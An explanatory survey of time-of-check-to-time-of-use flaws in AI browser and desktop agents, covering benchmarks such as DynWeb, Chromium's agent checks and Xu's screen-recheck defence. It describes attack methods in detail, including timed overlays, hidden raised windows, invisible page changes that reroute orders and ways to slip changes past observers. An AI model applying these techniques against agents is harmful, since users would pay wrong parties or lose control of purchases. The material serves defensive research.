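# Should an AI agent notice when its environment has silently changed?

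## What is a silent change, and why do agents act on old information?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly observing, deciding and acting through tools such as a web browser, a command line or a booking system. Its environment is everything it observes and acts on, including pages, files, records, windows, addresses and the tools themselves. Other people and programs use the same environment, so it keeps changing while the agent works. For example, a colleague might edit a document, or an advertisement might load late and push a button down the page.

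A silent change is a change in the environment that the agent did not make and is not told about. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, count a change as silent when the agent gets no changelog, version counter, timestamp or error alert. This leaves the agent with a stale observation, one that was true when the agent made it but no longer is. An agent that acts on a stale observation may open the wrong link or pay the wrong person. The error is hard to spot afterwards because the decision was sensible given the information the agent had.

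### The agent loop and the gap inside it

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a January 2026 post about the company's coding agent, describes the cycle that most agents share. The model receives text that includes the user's request, reasons, and calls a tool. The result comes back as a new observation, and the model revises its plan. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final response. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, runs this loop by feeding the model its observations and carrying out its actions.

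The model therefore receives only what the harness passes to it, which is usually a series of snapshots. An agent that operates a computer takes a screenshot, thinks, clicks, waits and takes another screenshot. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as blind between screenshots. Anything that appears and disappears between two screenshots is missing from the model's input.

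In each turn of the loop, the agent observes something at check time and acts on it at use time. The interval between them is the gap. Most of it is thinking time, since the model has to read the observation and write out its reasoning before the harness can act. For agents that browse the web, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, put a single reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds. On one widely used desktop benchmark, the gap averages about 6.5 seconds. During the gap, a web page keeps running its scripts and timers, and browsers give outside programs no standard way to freeze it. Human users never needed one, because a person who sees an advertisement slide under the cursor can usually hold back the click.

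Gaps can also last for days, because many agents keep notes from one session to the next. Ren and Zhang give the example of an assistant that reimburses a friend for dinner through the payment app Venmo. In the first session it looks up the friend's phone number in the contacts, finds the matching account, sends the money and stores the account in its memory. Some sessions later, the number belongs to a different contact. When the user makes the same request, the agent finds its old note, skips the lookup and pays the wrong person. The agent retrieved the right note, which was accurate when written but is now out of date.

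### The file race

Security engineers call this problem a TOCTOU flaw, for "time of check to time of use." A program checks a property of something, the property changes, and the program acts as though the check still held. Operating system designers met the problem in the 1970s, and two American research projects described it in reports of 1976 and 1978 as one of several kinds of timing error. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) was the first systematic study of the version that concerns files.

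The standard example is a program on a UNIX system that runs with the powers of root, the administrator account, even when an ordinary user starts it. The program saves data to a file that the user names. Root can write to any file, so the program must first check that the user is allowed to write to that file.

1. The program asks the operating system whether the user may write to `/tmp/X`. The user may.
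2. An attacker deletes `/tmp/X` and creates a new entry with the same name that leads to `/etc/passwd`, the system's password file.
3. The program opens `/tmp/X` and writes to it. With root's powers the opening succeeds, and the data goes into the password file.

Each call worked correctly. The weakness is in the path name, which the system looks up again at every use by going through the directories one by one. Anyone who can change an entry along the path can make the same name lead somewhere else. UNIX programs can also refer to a file by its file descriptor, which they receive when they open the file. The descriptor refers directly to the file, and another process cannot redirect it.

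According to Bishop and Dilger, an attacker can exploit such a flaw only if two conditions hold. The program must leave an interval between checking something and acting on the result, and the attacker must be able to change the thing checked before the program acts. The same program is safe from this attack if the file is in a directory that the attacker cannot modify.

One classic remedy is to hold a stable reference to a file, such as a descriptor, and use it for every operation. Bishop and Dilger ran a search tool over the mail program sendmail, which reported 24 suspicious intervals, and found by reading the code that five were real. In one, sendmail looked up a file's permissions by name and later set them by name again. An attacker who swapped the file in between could make a protected password file readable to everyone. The next version of sendmail set the permissions through a descriptor,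 so the swap no longer had any effect.

The other remedy is an atomic operation, which joins the check and the action so that nothing can change between them. For example, one system call creates a file only if no file of that name exists. Shortening the time between the check and the action is a weaker remedy. MITRE's *CWE-367*, the entry for this flaw in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, recommends it only where atomic operations are impossible, and warns that it "will not fix the problem". A lock, which keeps other programs away from the resource, helps only if the program takes it before the check.

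Agents make the old gap between check and use harder to deal with. In the file race, an attacker has only milliseconds to act, but an agent can leave its decision exposed for several seconds. The flaws are also harder to find. Bishop and Dilger could search sendmail's source code for a check followed by a use. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) point out in *Mind the Gap* that the classic defences assume a fixed program with a well-defined path through it, while an agent composes a new sequence of tool calls for each request. A reviewer therefore can't find the pairs of check and use in advance, because they don't exist until the model produces them.

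### Wrong target or failed reason

Jiang and colleagues turn the idea into a formal condition for web agents. Let s_c be the state of the page at check time, s_u its state at use time, and a the action that the model has chosen. Let Bind(a, s) stand for the concrete element or value that the action refers to in state s. A TOCTOU flaw occurs when

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

In words, the page has changed, and the same action now refers to a different thing. The second condition implies the first, since an action can refer to two different things only if the two states differ. It also excludes harmless changes. For example, a clock in the corner of the page keeps ticking during every gap, but a click on the "Buy" button still refers to that button.

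The phrase "element or value" covers two distinct failures. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a concert ticket if it costs no more than $600. The page shows a price of $500, and the model decides to click "Buy". In the first failure, a newsletter panel opens over the button while the model is still thinking, and the click lands on "Subscribe" instead. In the second, nothing on the page moves, but the price changes to $700 before the click. The agent clicks the right button, but its reason for clicking no longer holds, and it buys a ticket that exceeds the user's limit.

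Jiang and colleagues count the second version as a changed binding because the value has changed. That uses "binding" a little loosely, since a click on "Buy" points at a button in both states and the price is only a premise of the decision. Su and colleagues' definition fits both versions more easily. They call an action stale if it was valid on the screen the agent observed but a change in the screen, rather than in the agent, made it invalid by the time it took effect. The drawback is that somebody has to judge validity. Su and colleagues concede that it can't be observed directly when the agent acts, so their system has to estimate it.

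Bishop and Dilger had already made a similar distinction for files, between a name coming to refer to a different object and someone altering the object itself. A file descriptor protects against the first change but not the second. Similarly, web agents that locate a button by its identity in the page's code often cope with a layout change but still buy at the higher price. An expired login code causes the same kind of failure as the higher price, because the input field hasn't moved but the code the agent read a moment ago no longer works.

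The repairs also differ. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, built a set of small timing tests for agents that use graphical interfaces. In one test the agent must click a balloon that drifts across the screen. In another, a trading signal reverses, which changes the correct action. For the balloon, their controller keeps the decision to click and substitutes the newest position. When the intended operation no longer fits, the controller has to go back to the model for a new decision. Software can confirm that a button is still the same button without a record of why the agent is pressing it, but it can't determine that a price mattered unless the reason for the purchase was recorded. A cruder option is to stop at any change.

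### Three situations

Whether an agent should have noticed a change depends on the evidence it could have had before it acted. To work this out, Chen and Wang record when the change happens, when an observation becomes available, when the decision becomes final, and when the application receives the action. In another of their tests, the agent has to click a notification before it disappears. Two runs of this test show why the total delay is a poor guide to whether the agent should have noticed. In both runs, the click came 400 milliseconds after the observation and failed.

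In the first run, the notification disappeared after the decision had become final but before the click arrived. A more attentive or better trained model would have failed in the same way, because the evidence could not reach the model before it acted. Only delivering the click faster, or using software that blocks a click whose target has gone, could have changed the outcome.

In the second run, the notification had disappeared by the time the decision became final, but the latest observation still showed it. The model could have discovered this by looking again. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) builds office tasks around this situation. In one, an agent booking a clinic appointment opens a page that shows where the session takes place. When the agent makes a later request, the location changes in the clinic's records, with no immediate notice. The agent can revisit the original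 page at any time, so if it books for the old location, it has missed a chance to find out about the change. The payment to a stranger in Ren and Zhang's example is another such case, since the agent could have looked up the phone number again.

In the remaining case, the model had the evidence in front of it and carried on regardless. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, 2026) studies this case.

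(Correction: the last sentence above, beginning "*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, a study by", is a drafting error and should be deleted. The paragraph continues from here.)

Engländer (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested whether agents use what they find by leaving complete solutions where they would come across them. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, agents saw documentation for a command that returns the full solution in over 90% of attempts, but used the command in fewer than 7%. Nothing had changed during these tasks, and a model may pass over a leaked answer because using it looks like cheating, so the figure is an imperfect measure of inattention. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) offers more direct evidence from 100 cases in a simulated household where an agent's reasoning had neglected a new observation. Probes of the agents' internal beliefs showed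 that the observation barely changed a strong, mistaken belief. Because the researchers selected cases of neglect, the result is evidence about how neglect happens, but not how often.

Published results often merge these situations. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) groups failures to "perceive, verify, or internalize" a change into a single category, although the three verbs correspond roughly to the three situations. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents gave identical assessments before and after a change in 36.3% of the eligible episodes. They may never have gathered the new evidence, or they may have gathered it and drawn no conclusion. To address this problem, Kadu and colleagues separately record the page that the application served and the observation that reached the model, though even the second record does not prove that the model understood what it received.

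Which of the first two situations applies also depends on the harness. If the harness allows no further observation once the model has begun to think, the model cannot notice a change that happens during that time. It can notice the same change if the harness takes a fresh screenshot before each click and lets the model reconsider.

### Accidents, attacks and prompt injection

Most silent changes are accidents. Jiang and colleagues show an accidental change on the Forbes magazine homepage, where an advertisement loads a moment after the rest of the page and partly covers the area the agent means to click. A hostile site can produce the same effect on purpose by timing a panel to open a few seconds after the page has loaded. The attacker in their study controls a website that the agent visits but has no access to the agent, the model or its instructions. Each change looks like normal web behaviour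 to a human visitor.

Accidental changes and attacks affect the agent through the same mechanism, but an attack is more likely to do so. An attacker can time a change to fall within the gap and target what the agent is about to use, whereas an accidental change has to meet both conditions by chance.

Prompt injection is a different attack. The attacker plants instructions in a page, an email or a document, hoping that the model will follow them as if they came from the user. A silent change needs no instructions. The $500 price was correct when the model read it, and the $700 price is correct now, so a filter that looks for malicious text would find nothing. A model that never followed planted instructions would still click the wrong button. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveys 39 papers and traces the two problems to separate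 root causes. Prompt injection works because models have no firm boundary between data and instructions, while TOCTOU flaws arise because systems check something once and keep relying on the result. Lilienthal and Hong accordingly removed the injection tasks from the collection they used to build their own tests.

An attacker can still combine the two. Jiang and colleagues note that a misdirected click may take the agent to a page the attacker chose, where the attacker can exploit other weaknesses, and that page could contain planted instructions.

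### Noticing, re-checking, flagging and adapting

People who ask whether an agent "notices" a change may mean any of four things. Noticing, in the narrow sense, means recognizing that the environment differs from what the agent observed earlier. Re-checking means looking again, just before acting, at whatever the decision depends on. Flagging means telling the user or another overseer about an unexpected change. Adapting means revising the plan to fit the change and continuing the task.

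An agent can do one of these without the others. The ticket-buying agent may re-check the page and overlook the new price, or it may notice the price without re-checking because it appears in a screenshot taken for another purpose. Once it has noticed, it may adapt by choosing a cheaper seat without telling the user, who then has a different ticket and no explanation. It may instead flag the new price and wait.

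A test that scores only one of the four can therefore mislead about the others. Kadu and colleagues score whether the agent commits the correct booking, and they report return visits to the source page separately, as behaviour. An agent can pass without telling anyone that the location moved. In the safeguard that Jiang and colleagues propose, by contrast, software watches the page during the gap, cancels the pending action if anything relevant has changed, and alerts the user, who learns of the change even though the model has not noticed it. The software occasionally stops the action or warns the user over a change that did not matter to the action, such as an advertisement that refreshes in a corner of the page.

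## What happens when a web page changes before the agent clicks?

Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark, DynWeb, to test what browser agents do when a page changes after they check it but before they act. It contains nine purpose-built web pages, each with a short instruction, a scheduled change, and a rule for judging whether the agent acted on stale information. The pages otherwise work normally and the tasks are simple, so any failure is probably due to the change. Five more cases use live websites that change on their own.

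### Three kinds of change

A layout change puts something else where the agent is about to click. In one DynWeb case, the agent has to buy an item on a shopping page. The agent sees the item while the page is still loading. An advertisement then appears in the item's place and pushes the item down, so a click on the old position opens the advertisement. In the other two constructed cases, a subscription panel opens over the link to an article, and a rotating banner moves on from the advertisement the user asked for. The live cases use the rotating banners on the eBay and Amazon homepages.

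A data change leaves the button in place but alters the information the agent used to make its decision. In the main example, while the model is planning, a plane fare rises from $500 to $700, past the user's $600 limit. The page that opens after the click doesn't show the new fare, so the agent has no later chance to catch the mistake. Other cases involve a share price that climbs and then drops, an item that sells out, and an auction bid that passes the user's limit.

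An expiring state works only for a limited time. In one case, a page issues a one-time login code. If the agent submits the code after it expires, the site rejects it and sends the agent back to try again, so an agent that always takes longer than the code lasts will loop indefinitely. The other case is a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs) with a countdown.

Some of DynWeb's live data cases are stronger evidence than others. Two of them ask the agent to report the current price of Apple shares or Bitcoin from a page that refreshes every few seconds. Under DynWeb's rule, the agent fails if the displayed price has changed by the time the agent answers. A person who read the price and typed a reply would often fail too, usually with no harm done. The third case, in which the agent enters a value in a shared Google Sheets document while other people may be editing the same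 cell, is closer to a real problem. DynWeb has no live case of an expiring state.

### How the agents did

Jiang and colleagues ran ten open-source agents from GitHub, including demonstration agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Seven click on screen coordinates, and the other three (Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use) act on elements in the page's code.

| Kind of change | Built cases | Live cases | Seven agents that click coordinates | Three agents that act on elements |
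|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 3 | 2 | Failed every case | Passed every case |
| Data | 4 | 3 | Failed every case | Failed every case |
| Expiring state | 2 | 0 | Failed every case | Failed every case |

Of 140 pairings of an agent with a case, 125 ended in failure. The other 15 paired the three element-based agents with the five layout cases.

The results are this uniform partly because of the design. The built pages are scheduled to change during the gap, and the live sites have content that is known to change. The table therefore shows what happens when a relevant change falls in the gap, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. DynWeb also measures only the mismatch, not the consequences of the wrong click, since those depend on where the click leads.

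### Clicking a place or clicking an element

A browser holds each page as a tree of elements, such as headings, links and buttons, called the DOM (document object model). A coordinate-based agent usually works from a screenshot. The model chooses a point, perhaps 640 pixels across and 410 down, and the harness clicks there. The browser determines which element is at that point only when the click arrives, so if an advertisement has appeared there since the screenshot, the agent clicks the advertisement.

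An element-based agent chooses an element, such as a button, and the harness keeps a reference to it. The reference still leads to the same button after the page shifts. If the button has disappeared, the action usually fails with an error instead of landing on something else. But the reference also stays valid when the content behind it changes, so it doesn't protect against a new price.

How the agent sees the page matters less than how it acts. Midscene, one of the ten agents, reads the page's structure but acts by coordinate, and it failed all five layout cases. WebVoyager and Browser-Use also read the page's structure, along with screenshots, but they act on elements and passed.

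Coordinate-based agents are still common. Han (2026), in *WebFovea*, lists Anthropic's and Google's computer-use agents among them, and describes his own, which came second in a competition for finding information on live websites. One reason to use screenshots is that a page's code can differ from what it displays. Some sites that Han's agent visited used custom fonts, so the digits on the screen did not match the characters in the code. An agent can avoid this problem by reading the screenshot, and still act on elements instead of coordinates.

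It also matters when software looks up the element at the point the model chose. To operate dropdown menus, Han's harness finds that element and sets the option directly, because the browser draws some menus outside the page, where a screenshot doesn't capture them. This would not help if a late advertisement shifted the layout, because the harness looks up the element when it acts. To protect against layout changes, it would have to look up the element in the page as the model observed it.

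### A check just before the click

Element references don't address data changes or expiring states, so Jiang and colleagues propose a check that covers all three kinds of change. The check uses two features that browsers already offer to scripts. MutationObserver reports changes to the DOM, such as new or deleted elements and altered text. ResizeObserver reports when an element changes size.

1. The harness captures the page for the model and switches on both observers.
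2. While the model plans, the observers log changes to the page.
3. Once the model has chosen an action, the harness reads the log immediately before carrying the action out.
4. If the log is empty, the harness goes ahead. If it contains anything, the harness cancels the action, clears the log and alerts the user.

A filter keeps some irrelevant changes out of the log. It lets through changes to attributes that affect what an element does or means, such as a link's address or whether a button is disabled, but not changes to background colour.

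Jiang and colleagues tested the check on OpenAI's demonstration agent. They ran each of the 14 cases ten times and counted a case as a failure if the agent acted on stale information in any run. The agent failed all 14 cases without the check, but never acted on stale information in the 140 runs with it. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each turn, which is negligible compared with the model's reasoning time.

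Adding a line to the agent's instructions telling it to be cautious about page updates made no measurable difference, and the agent still failed on every kind of change. A warning can't give the model information about changes that happen after its last screenshot. Even if the warning prompts the model to take another screenshot, the page can change again while the model processes it.

The counting rule is strict on the defence, but it could hide a partial benefit from the warning, because a case would still count as a failure even if the warning had prevented nine failures out of ten. It is safer to conclude that the warning never made a case reliably safe than that it had no effect. Better information after an action may not be enough either. Han's harness gives the model a note when its last action produced no detectable change on the page. These notes alone did not change the model's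 behaviour, and Han paired them with limits that the harness enforces.

### A cancelled action is not a finished task

The 0% figure means the agent never acted on stale information in these runs. It doesn't measure whether the agent completed its tasks, and Jiang and colleagues don't report a completion rate with the check switched on.

For the plane ticket, cancelling is the outcome the user wants, because the fare is over the limit. For the article, the user asked for a summary but receives an alert about a subscription panel. The agent would have to close the panel and try again, but the published procedure ends at the alert. Cancelling helps least with the login code. It avoids a rejected attempt, but the code has still expired, and the agent needs a fresh one with no more time to use it than before. The agent could submit a code in time only if it planned faster or if the harness copied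 the code across without waiting for the model.

The check also cancels actions over harmless changes, which the formal definition of the flaw excludes. It tests only whether the page has changed in a way that passes the filter, and each tick of a clock passes because it changes the page's text. If a login page shows its countdown as text, the check would cancel even a login submitted before time runs out.

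The rotating banners cause more trouble. Suppose that a banner changes every five seconds and the model needs ten seconds to plan. The log will contain an entry before every action, and the harness will cancel every click on that page, including clicks on links far from the banner. Cancelling every click also prevents wrong clicks, so a case like this can contribute to a perfect score. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements and widgets cause unnecessary pauses and alerts, and they suggest that website owners keep advertising away from the main controls and avoid needless movement. But they don't measure how often false alarms occur in either their main results or their appendix. Anyone deciding whether to use the check would need to know that frequency and the consequences of each false alarm.

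One could make the comparison less sensitive. Before and after each action, Han's harness records a short fingerprint of the page: its address and title, the number of elements, the length of the text, the scroll position and which element has the keyboard focus. Clocks and rotating banners don't affect it, because the new text is as long as the old. Han uses the fingerprint to check whether an action had any effect, and it works well enough for that. It would fail as a check before a purchase, because "$500" and "$700" have the same number of characters. Han ran into a similar problem when one tooltip replaced another of equal length and the harness reported no change. For actions of that type, the harness now compares a hash of the page's text, a short code that changes whenever the text does, including when a clock ticks.

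Checking only the "Buy" button and the fare beside it would catch the price rise without flagging the banner, but neither approach records that the fare matters.

Jiang and colleagues also consider checking after the action. The agent would observe the resulting page, and a language model would judge whether it matches what the agent intended. If a click opened a subscription form, this check could catch the mistake and the agent could go back, but it would come too late to stop a purchase. It also requires an extra observation and an extra model call at each step, and the verdict may differ from one run to the next.

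### The remaining 0.13 seconds

The page can still change after the agent reads the log but before it clicks. The observers also report changes with a slight delay, so a change just before the check may not appear in the log. Jiang and colleagues measured the remaining gap at about 0.13 seconds, roughly 77 times shorter than a planning time of ten seconds.

Their appendix examines whether an attacker could still hit this interval. The attacker can schedule a change but doesn't know exactly when the model will finish planning. Let planning take a random time, spread evenly between a and b seconds, and let w be the length of the remaining gap. If the attacker schedules the change for time t, the change falls in the gap with probability

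p(t) = max{0, min(b, t) − max(a, t − w)} / (b − a).

As long as the gap is shorter than the range of planning times, the attacker's chance of hitting it is at most w / (b − a). Unpredictable timing therefore protects the agent. If the agent always took exactly ten seconds, b − a would be zero, and an attacker who knew this could hit the gap on every visit.

In the experiment, planning took between 10 and 15 seconds. With a gap of 0.13 seconds, the formula gives a maximum chance of 2.6% (0.13 / 5). The measured rates were about a tenth of that. A change scheduled at 13 seconds succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials, and a change at a random time between 10 and 15 seconds succeeded in 3 of 1,000. Jiang and colleagues caution that the formula is only a rough guide, because real planning times have no firm bounds and the gap varies in length.

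A rate of 0.3% is low for a single user, but a site that received 10,000 visits from agents could still expect about 30 misdirected clicks. The attackers in this experiment were also unsophisticated, since both relied on a timer. A web page can instead respond to the pointer, because browsers notify its scripts when the pointer moves onto an element and again when the button goes down. If the harness moves the pointer before it clicks, a hostile page could wait for that signal instead of guessing when the click will come. Jiang and colleagues accept that a page may change during the action itself, but they didn't test such an attack.

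An attacker might also try to keep the change out of the log. A script can slide an existing panel over a button without adding or resizing any element. The attributes that Jiang and colleagues name in their filter don't include the inline style attribute, which a script might use for this. Their appendix varies the timing of the attack but not its form, so the low success rates apply to changes the observers can detect.

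### Building the check into the browser

No harness can completely close the gap between checking the page and clicking from outside the browser, because browsers give it no way to do both in one atomic operation. Jiang and colleagues propose two features that browser makers could add.

The first is a brief local freeze. The browser would stop scripts from altering one part of the page, such as the area around a button, while the rest carried on. The harness could then compare the frozen area with what the model observed, click, and end the freeze. The freeze would need to last only for the check and the click, so it would not hold up the page while the model thinks. But a browser can freeze only its own copy of the page, so the airline's server can still raise the fare and a login code can still expire.

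The other proposal is to attach a precondition to the action. The harness would send the browser a click together with a condition, for example that the target is still the same element in the same position. The browser would click only if the condition held. Otherwise it would return an error explaining the mismatch, and the agent could look at the page again and replan. This resembles a conditional write in a database, which succeeds only if the record hasn't changed since the writer last read it.

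Google has built something similar into Chrome for the browser's own Gemini agent, but outside agents can't use it. Chromium (2025), the open-source project on which Chrome is based, keeps the page content that the agent last observed. Just before an action, it runs a check against that content, labelled "TOCTOU" in the source code, and ends the action if the check fails. For a click on a coordinate, the browser looks up which element was at that point in the observed page and which element is there now. Han's dropdown tool lacks this early lookup. Chromium sends the agent a specific error code if the element has disappeared, been replaced by a different one, or been covered.

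The check tolerates some changes that Jiang and colleagues' monitor would stop for. When the agent has named an element and that element has moved, Chromium logs the movement and lets the action proceed, which is reasonable because the reference still leads to the right element. A banner that rotates elsewhere on the page has no effect. But false alarms are still a concern. According to a comment in Chromium's code, more checks are needed so that the browser doesn't "drop actions unnecessarily" on pages with unusual shapes.

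This protection has gaps too. If the browser has no record of an observed element to compare, the check on that element passes. Several of the mismatches stop the action only if a feature switch is on; otherwise, the code just logs them. Most importantly for the plane ticket, Chromium compares only which element is at the target and whether anything obscures it. It doesn't compare the text, so the check would pass if the fare rose to $700 beside an unchanged "Buy" button.

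Some actions take longer than a click. Typing a sentence, for example, involves many separate key presses, and according to notes in Chromium, part of such an action may succeed while another part fails. A check before the first key press may miss changes that happen during typing. Chrome Story's *Chromium Merges Fix for Form-Filling Failures in Chrome’s Gemini Agent* (2026) reports a bug in which the agent wrote saved details straight into a form without first clicking the field. This could fail when the browser's stored description of the form was out of date.

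A precondition also has to refer to the live page. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across cloud servers and personal devices, gives each recorded observation a revision number and rejects any action planned from an older revision. In a small test, an outside program changed the selected option on a page from A to B after the agent had observed it. The system rejected the outdated action in both attempts when it had recorded a new snapshot since the change. Without a new snapshot, it let the action through in both attempts, as it did with no check at all. The revision number changes only when the system records a new snapshot, so the check can't detect changes made since the last one.

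Even a condition checked against the live page protects only against changes in what it covers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the harness could send a digest, a short code computed from the relevant parts of the page. If those parts included the fare, the browser would block the purchase at $700. It would also block a cheaper ticket at $450, because a digest can show only whether the text is identical. For this task, the browser should instead check that the fare is at most $600. That limit isn't on the page, so the model would have to take it from the user's request and attach it to the click.

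## Can an agent that controls a whole desktop be protected by checking the screen again?

Many agents operate a whole computer instead of a single browser. They open files, switch between programs and answer dialog boxes, usually by taking a screenshot and clicking a point on it. Software that monitors a page from inside the browser can only partly protect them, because another program can open a window in front of the browser without altering the page. An agent can instead take a second screenshot just before each click and compare it with the first. This works well against large visible changes and changes close to the click, but not against changes that leave the screen looking the same. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) presents such a check and reports tests on changes that show on the screen and changes that don't.

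### The gap on a desktop

Xu measured the gap for an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent did ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs on a Linux computer, including managing files, running terminal commands and using a browser. The harness recorded when it captured each screenshot and when it sent the resulting click or keystroke. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

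The average is rough because it comes from only ten tasks. With a standard deviation of 3.59 seconds, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 9 seconds. The gap also depends on the task, and averaged 4.06 seconds on a simple checkout page that Xu used later. But even the shortest gap is long enough for the screen to change, since a program can open a window in tens of milliseconds.

### What the attacker already has

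The attacker in this study runs a program in the same desktop session as the agent, with ordinary user privileges. The program might arrive as a malicious application, a browser extension or a compromised component of legitimate software. It can't alter the agent's code, its instructions or its connection to the model. The attacker uses it to make the agent's next click land on something the attacker chose.

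This assumes much more than the attack Jiang and colleagues studied, which requires only control of a website. A program with the user's permissions can often read or delete the user's files directly. On X11, the Linux window system in these tests, it can usually send its own clicks. Such an attacker may have little need for the agent, except to get around a restriction that applies to the program but not the agent.

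The results are therefore more useful as evidence of what happens when windows change during the gap than as an estimate of the added danger from malware. Windows also change without an attack, such as when a calendar reminder or an update prompt appears.

### Three kinds of change

Xu tested three kinds of change, each made one second after the agent's screenshot.

- **A covering window.** A new window opens while the model is thinking. It came in three versions: a small banner in a corner, a warning dialog in the centre, and a window that filled the screen.
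- **A raised window.** A program prepares a window in advance but keeps it hidden, so the screenshot shows only a normal checkout page. The program then brings the window to the front, over the "Place Order" button. In one version, the window asked for confirmation of a $9,999 transfer.
- **An invisible change.** The checkout page is altered so that the order goes to a different address, but every pixel stays the same.

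The corner banner and the central dialog never redirected a click. The banner was too far from the target, and the dialog usually led the agent to report that it couldn't proceed, so the attacker only prevented the task from being finished. The table shows how often the other changes redirected the action with no defence running.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
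| Covering window (full screen) | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Raised window | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| Invisible change | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

The raised window had such varied results because the models click at different points. The window was only 80 pixels high, and Xu had placed it where Claude tends to click. GPT-4o clicked about 50 pixels lower, so it hit the window only sometimes. Qwen's clicks landed 5 to 20 pixels below the window's lower edge and missed it every time, although Qwen had not noticed the change and was no more careful than the other models. Xu expects that an attacker who knew where a particular model clicks could move the window and succeed almost every time. This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it.

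Each percentage comes from 45 trials, with three tasks repeated 15 times each. Xu also presents a larger benchmark, DesktopTOCTOU-Bench, with 50 scenarios involving files, messages, system settings, access to data and administrator prompts. But the published success rates cover only a few tasks, and all the trials of the raised window and the invisible change use the same checkout page. These results show that the mechanism works, but not how much its success rate varies between applications.

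### Three comparisons before each click

Xu's defence runs in the harness and needs no change to the model. After the model chooses a click, the harness takes a new screenshot and makes three comparisons.

1. It compares a square around the click point, 160 pixels on each side, with the same square in the original screenshot. The measure is structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical images. The harness cancels the click if the score is below 0.92.
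2. It compares the rest of the screen. A pixel counts as changed if its brightness differs by more than 20 on a scale of 0 to 255. The harness cancels the click if more than 0.2% of the pixels have changed.
3. It compares the lists of open windows. The harness cancels the click if a new window has a word such as "alert" or "warning" in its title.

The comparisons take less than 0.1 seconds. Asking a model to look at the new screenshot would take about five seconds.

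With Claude as the agent, the check stopped the attack in all 180 trials, 135 with a covering window and 45 with a raised window. No single comparison would have caught them all. The whole-screen comparison caught the corner banners and central dialogs, which didn't change the square around the click. Only the comparison of that square caught the raised window, because the change fell almost entirely inside the square, which the whole-screen comparison leaves out. The list of windows didn't help with the raised window because the program had opened it before the first screenshot. The list is also a weak defence because an attacker can choose a window title without the suspicious words.

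The check also stopped the raised window in all but one trial with GPT-4o and Qwen. In that trial, Qwen took 35.2 seconds to act, and the covering window had closed automatically after 30 seconds, so there was nothing to intercept.

The similarity threshold leaves little room for error. Harmless scenes scored above 0.97, and the attacks used to set the threshold scored 0.63 and 0.54. But across all models and tasks, the raised window scored as high as 0.89, just 0.03 below the limit. An attacker could try to push the score higher by making the window resemble the page behind it. All the changes also came at a fixed time after the screenshot, so the tests don't cover an attacker who waits until the check has finished.

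### What counts as a false alarm

Of the 180 interceptions, 45 were for corner banners that would not have redirected a click. These stops were therefore false alarms, although Xu counts them as successes. A colleague's chat message appearing in the same corner would probably stop the agent too.

The central dialogs account for another 45 interceptions. They also redirected no clicks, although they did interfere with the task. Judging by the results without a defence, a click would have gone to the attacker in about 75 of the 180 trials (30 with a full-screen window and 45 with a raised one), and the check stopped all of these.

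In 30 trials without an attacker, the check raised no false alarms. This is encouraging, but the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%. At that rate, there would be about a 4% chance of seeing no false alarms in 30 trials. Even a 5% rate would disrupt long tasks, since only about one in five tasks with 30 harmless clicks would finish without an interruption.

The trial conditions were also favourable, because the clean Ubuntu desktop changed less than 0.05% of its pixels each second. On a 1920-by-1080 screen, the 0.2% limit equals the area of a square about 64 pixels wide. A playing video or a page that is still loading would easily exceed it. Xu suggests adjusting the thresholds for each type of desktop, but a limit loose enough to ignore a video would also miss a small banner.

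The same limit also lets through small changes that matter. If a fare rises from $500 to $700, one digit changes, which alters perhaps a few hundred pixels. The whole-screen comparison needs more than 4,000 to detect a change. Unless the fare is within 80 pixels of the click point, the agent would buy the ticket at the higher price. Xu's tests don't include this kind of change.

### Changes with no visible trace

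When the change was invisible, the check stopped one of 45 trials with Claude, and only because an unrelated animation in the browser had altered enough pixels. In the other 44, the order still went to the attacker's address. The results for GPT-4o and Qwen were just as poor.

If two states of a page produce the same image, better thresholds or a sharper screenshot won't help an agent distinguish them. Timing hardly matters here either, although Xu treats the invisible change as a timing problem. If the page had changed before the first screenshot, the model would have seen the same button and clicked it anyway.

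*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trap. The Microsoft team built a blog page whose "Enter the blog" button was lined up with a hidden form that made a simulated payment. They asked OpenAI's Operator agent to enter the blog and summarize the latest post. Operator clicked the only button it could see and submitted the payment form. The team attributes this partly to a TOCTOU mismatch, but the trap works even if nothing changes between the agent's look at the screen and its click, and a human visitor could have fallen for it too. The team reported the problem to OpenAI, which has since added mitigations.

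The harness has to inspect something other than the screen to detect such a trap. Jones and colleagues recommend checking what a button does in the page's code at the moment of the click. They would also require the user to authenticate again before a payment, a safeguard that doesn't depend on what the agent saw. Xu proposes adding a fingerprint of the page's code to the three comparisons, but leaves this to future work. The page's code can reveal a changed destination but not a window that belongs to another program, so code checks and screen checks complement each other.

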